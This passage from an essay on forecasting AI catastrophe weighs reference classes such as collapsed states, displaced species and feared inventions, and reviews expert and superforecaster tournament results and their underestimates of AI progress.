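- People cite the class to end the discussion, as if it made any further argument unnecessary.

Yudkowsky gave several examples of people's favourite reference classes. The economist Robin Hanson compared AI with the farming and industrial revolutions, and so expected many AI systems competing in a crowded economy. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compared it with technologies that improve exponentially, and expected the results to benefit humanity. Yudkowsky thought the outside view worked well for predicting how long someone's Christmas shopping would take, because one year's shopping is much like another's. For events decades away, he thought choosing a class amounted to assuming the conclusion.

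Others in these discussions pointed to cases where the outside view had worked well over long periods. People have repeatedly feared that the world was about to run out of coal, food or oil, and the long record of economic growth was a better guide than the details of each shortage. Yudkowsky replied with nuclear weapons, the moon landing and the internet, which no one could have predicted by assuming that unprecedented things never happen. People remembered the examples on both lists because they fit, so the lists don't show which method is right more often.

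Another critic objected to the definition. Under the second and third marks, a person playing reference class tennis is already reasoning badly, so accusing someone of it doesn't show that their comparison is wrong. The accuser still has to show that the new case differs from the old ones in a way that matters.

Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not very damaging. He thinks some reference classes are more plausible than others, even when there are many, and that the spread of their frequencies can suggest a reasonable range of probabilities. He treats a reference class as a starting point, and suggests updating from it according to how strongly each further argument favours catastrophe.

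This answers the first and third marks well but doesn't address the second. If AI is unlike every member of every class, their combined range could still exclude the right answer. The second mark is also the most serious problem for arguments from collapse. The Hittite, Maya and western Roman states all depended on farmers' harvests and labour and were vulnerable to rivals. A machine takeover differs from these cases much more than they differ from one another. A modern state weakened by mass unemployment and a divided elite is closer to them, so the objection has less force there.

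### Can any class justify a number for policy?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base costly decisions on estimates of extinction risk from AI, whichever reference class they come from. They accept that no class is ever clearly correct, and say AI differs from other risks in degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might change by 20 percent depending on the data used, which is good enough for selling insurance. But they think the available classes contain almost no relevant information about extinction from AI. The industrial revolution and the extinction of animals do not show whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and those are the main uncertainties.

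They consider two other ways to justify a number. One is to deduce it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. The other is to trust forecasters who have been right before, but a record of predicting elections isn't much evidence of skill at predicting human extinction.

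Even a long record of forecasts would hardly help us judge forecasts of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 percent and so greatly exaggerates the rarest risks. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell which forecaster was better using the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy.

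Their objection is political as well as statistical. A government that restricts the release of AI models burdens companies and researchers, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. A number from a forecaster's intuition doesn't provide one.

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Someone who calls the risk from AI negligible is also giving an estimate, but a vague one. Probabilities make disagreements clearer, and forecasters can revise them as evidence arrives. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34 percent. By February 11 they had raised it to 70 percent, while news articles still conflicted. Russia invaded on February 24.

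One of Hickman's own examples unintentionally supports using numbers. A sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack at 1 percent, and would raise the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of reaching a one-in-a-thousand risk implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's estimate. Nobody could find this mistake if the sceptic had said only that the risk was "very unlikely but would worry me more after an attack".

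The Ukraine example is less convincing. Forecasters could see troops gathering at the border, and they learned the answer within three months. People estimating the risk of human extinction by 2100 get no such feedback. Hickman makes a good case for using probabilities to think and argue, but this doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower point that a government can't justify an expensive policy just by citing a probability. A government also shouldn't justify doing nothing just by citing a low estimate, since inaction is harmful too if the risk is real.

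*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) agrees that AI catastrophe has no precedents or close analogies, and notes that experts' estimates of its probability range from zero to almost 100 percent. Instead of choosing among these estimates, it examines how much risk society should accept in return for the faster economic growth that AI could bring. Answering this question doesn't require a reference class, but a government using the answer would still need some idea of whether the actual risk was above that limit.

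### How well have forecasters done on AI?

The best test of these methods so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how, between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Superforecasters are usually trained to start from a base rate and adjust it, so the tournament was partly a test of the outside view.

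In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The AI experts also disagreed with each other, with a quarter at 0.25 percent or lower and a quarter at 12 percent or higher. Four months of discussion, with incentives to persuade the other side, barely changed either group's views.

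For its follow-up study, the institute chose 22 people who disagreed especially strongly about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Much of their disagreement came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI, so agreeing on a reference class would probably not have settled it.

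By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the forecasts with what happened. Both the experts and the superforecasters had badly underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

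On other subjects, the forecasters were too optimistic about technology. They expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than they did, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Across all questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. Both rules are crude versions of the outside view. They did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no catastrophe would do just as well every year until a catastrophe happened, so the success of these rules is weak support for relying on base rates for rare disasters.

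The superforecasters' larger errors on AI suggest that their general skill gave them no advantage in predicting this technology. The errors don't show that the more worried experts are right about extinction, because accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk.

The institute has since set up a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and reported its first results in a paper of the same name (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the mathematical Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. That happened in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that its model had settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Scientific American noted that this was only the second of the seven problems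 to be solved. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid had developed, but the forecast also counted substantial help from AI.

The event is consistent with a forecast of 60 percent. But if the experts had spread that probability evenly over the years to 2040, they would have given the event only about a 4 percent chance of happening in any one year.

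The panel's shorter-term forecasts were also low. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's median expert, surveyed in April and May, expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours on this measure by the end of 2026. METR measured an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed. Both experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 since the previous summer, the superforecasters by about twice as much.

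Not every forecast has been too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that a group's combined predictions for 2025 were about right on AI benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Forecasts for the coming year are probably easier to get right than forecasts for several years ahead, because a small error in the growth rate has less time to build up.

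Faster progress changes only part of a risk estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a superforecaster reached 0.38 percent by putting the chance of extremely capable AI by 2100 at 50 percent, and the chance that such AI would then cause extinction at 0.76 percent. Learning that extremely capable AI was certain would only double the estimate, to 0.76 percent. To reach the AI experts' 3 percent, the superforecaster would also have to think such AI about four times as dangerous. A record of being surprised by what AI can do is good evidence about whether people will develop extremely capable AI, but not about whether it would cause extinction.

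### How to choose a class

There is no formula for choosing a reference class, but some choices are easier to defend than others. A good class for AI catastrophe should meet four conditions:

- **Shared causes:** the process behind the past outcomes could plausibly operate in the case of AI.
- **Comparable outcomes:** the past cases ended in something like the catastrophe in question.
- **Enough cases:** there are enough independent cases, including those where nothing went wrong, to estimate a frequency.
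- **Selection before seeing the answer:** the forecaster chose the class and the way of counting before knowing what probability they would produce.

Collapsed states meet the first condition only for some kinds of AI catastrophe. Elite competition, extraction and failures that spread between connected societies could all occur in a world with advanced AI, especially in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, but they have little to do with a sudden takeover by machines. The outcomes are not very comparable either, because past collapses were regional and most recorded state endings were not collapses.

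Researchers have recorded the ends of hundreds of states, more cases than most rival reference classes contain, but far fewer are confirmed collapses, and some of those had a common cause. The lists of states were compiled for other purposes, so they are harder to tailor to a conclusion about AI. A forecaster can still tailor the estimate by deciding afterwards whether to count every ending or only collapses, which can change it several-fold.

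Displaced species are a closer match for an AI takeover. Many large animals died out because humans were more capable and used the land and the animals for their own ends. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that hunting and disease might be irrelevant to AI, but sees them as examples of a newcomer expanding without regard for those already there. The outcomes are comparable too, since some species died out, while others, like gorillas, survived but lost control of their future. However, animals did not design humans and could not test them first.

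Thousands of species have lived alongside humans, but they are weak evidence about what a far more capable newcomer does, because humans are the only clear example of one. The extinctions humans caused are many observations of one newcomer, much as the falls of several Bronze Age palaces may be several observations of one crisis. The class also does badly on the fourth condition. People worried about superintelligent AI were already using the fate of other species to explain their concern before anyone calculated a rate from it, and the choice between humans, apes and primates changes that rate by a factor of 450.

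AI most obviously belongs to the class of past inventions, but it may not share their causes of harm, since feared inventions do harm in very different ways and no earlier one could make its own plans. People have feared enough inventions to show that most fears of extinction were exaggerated or at least premature. But because none of these inventions caused extinction, an estimate of extinction risk based on them depends heavily on the prior and on whether the forecaster counts ten kinds of invention or 90 separate ones.

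Displaced species and conquests are therefore more relevant than collapsed states for estimating the chance of a sudden takeover, although neither provides a reliable frequency. Collapsed states are more relevant to a slow weakening of institutions, and their record is larger and better documented. Averaging all the classes would hide this difference. If a forecaster gave equal weight to the displaced species' 6.7 percent and the known extinction threats' 0.005 percent, the result would be about 3.4 percent, which describes neither class.

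Forecasters would do better to estimate each kind of catastrophe separately, and to write down the reference class, the counting rule and the reasons for any adjustment before calculating anything. Other people could then check whether a different but equally reasonable rule would change the answer by a few percent or by a factor of a hundred.
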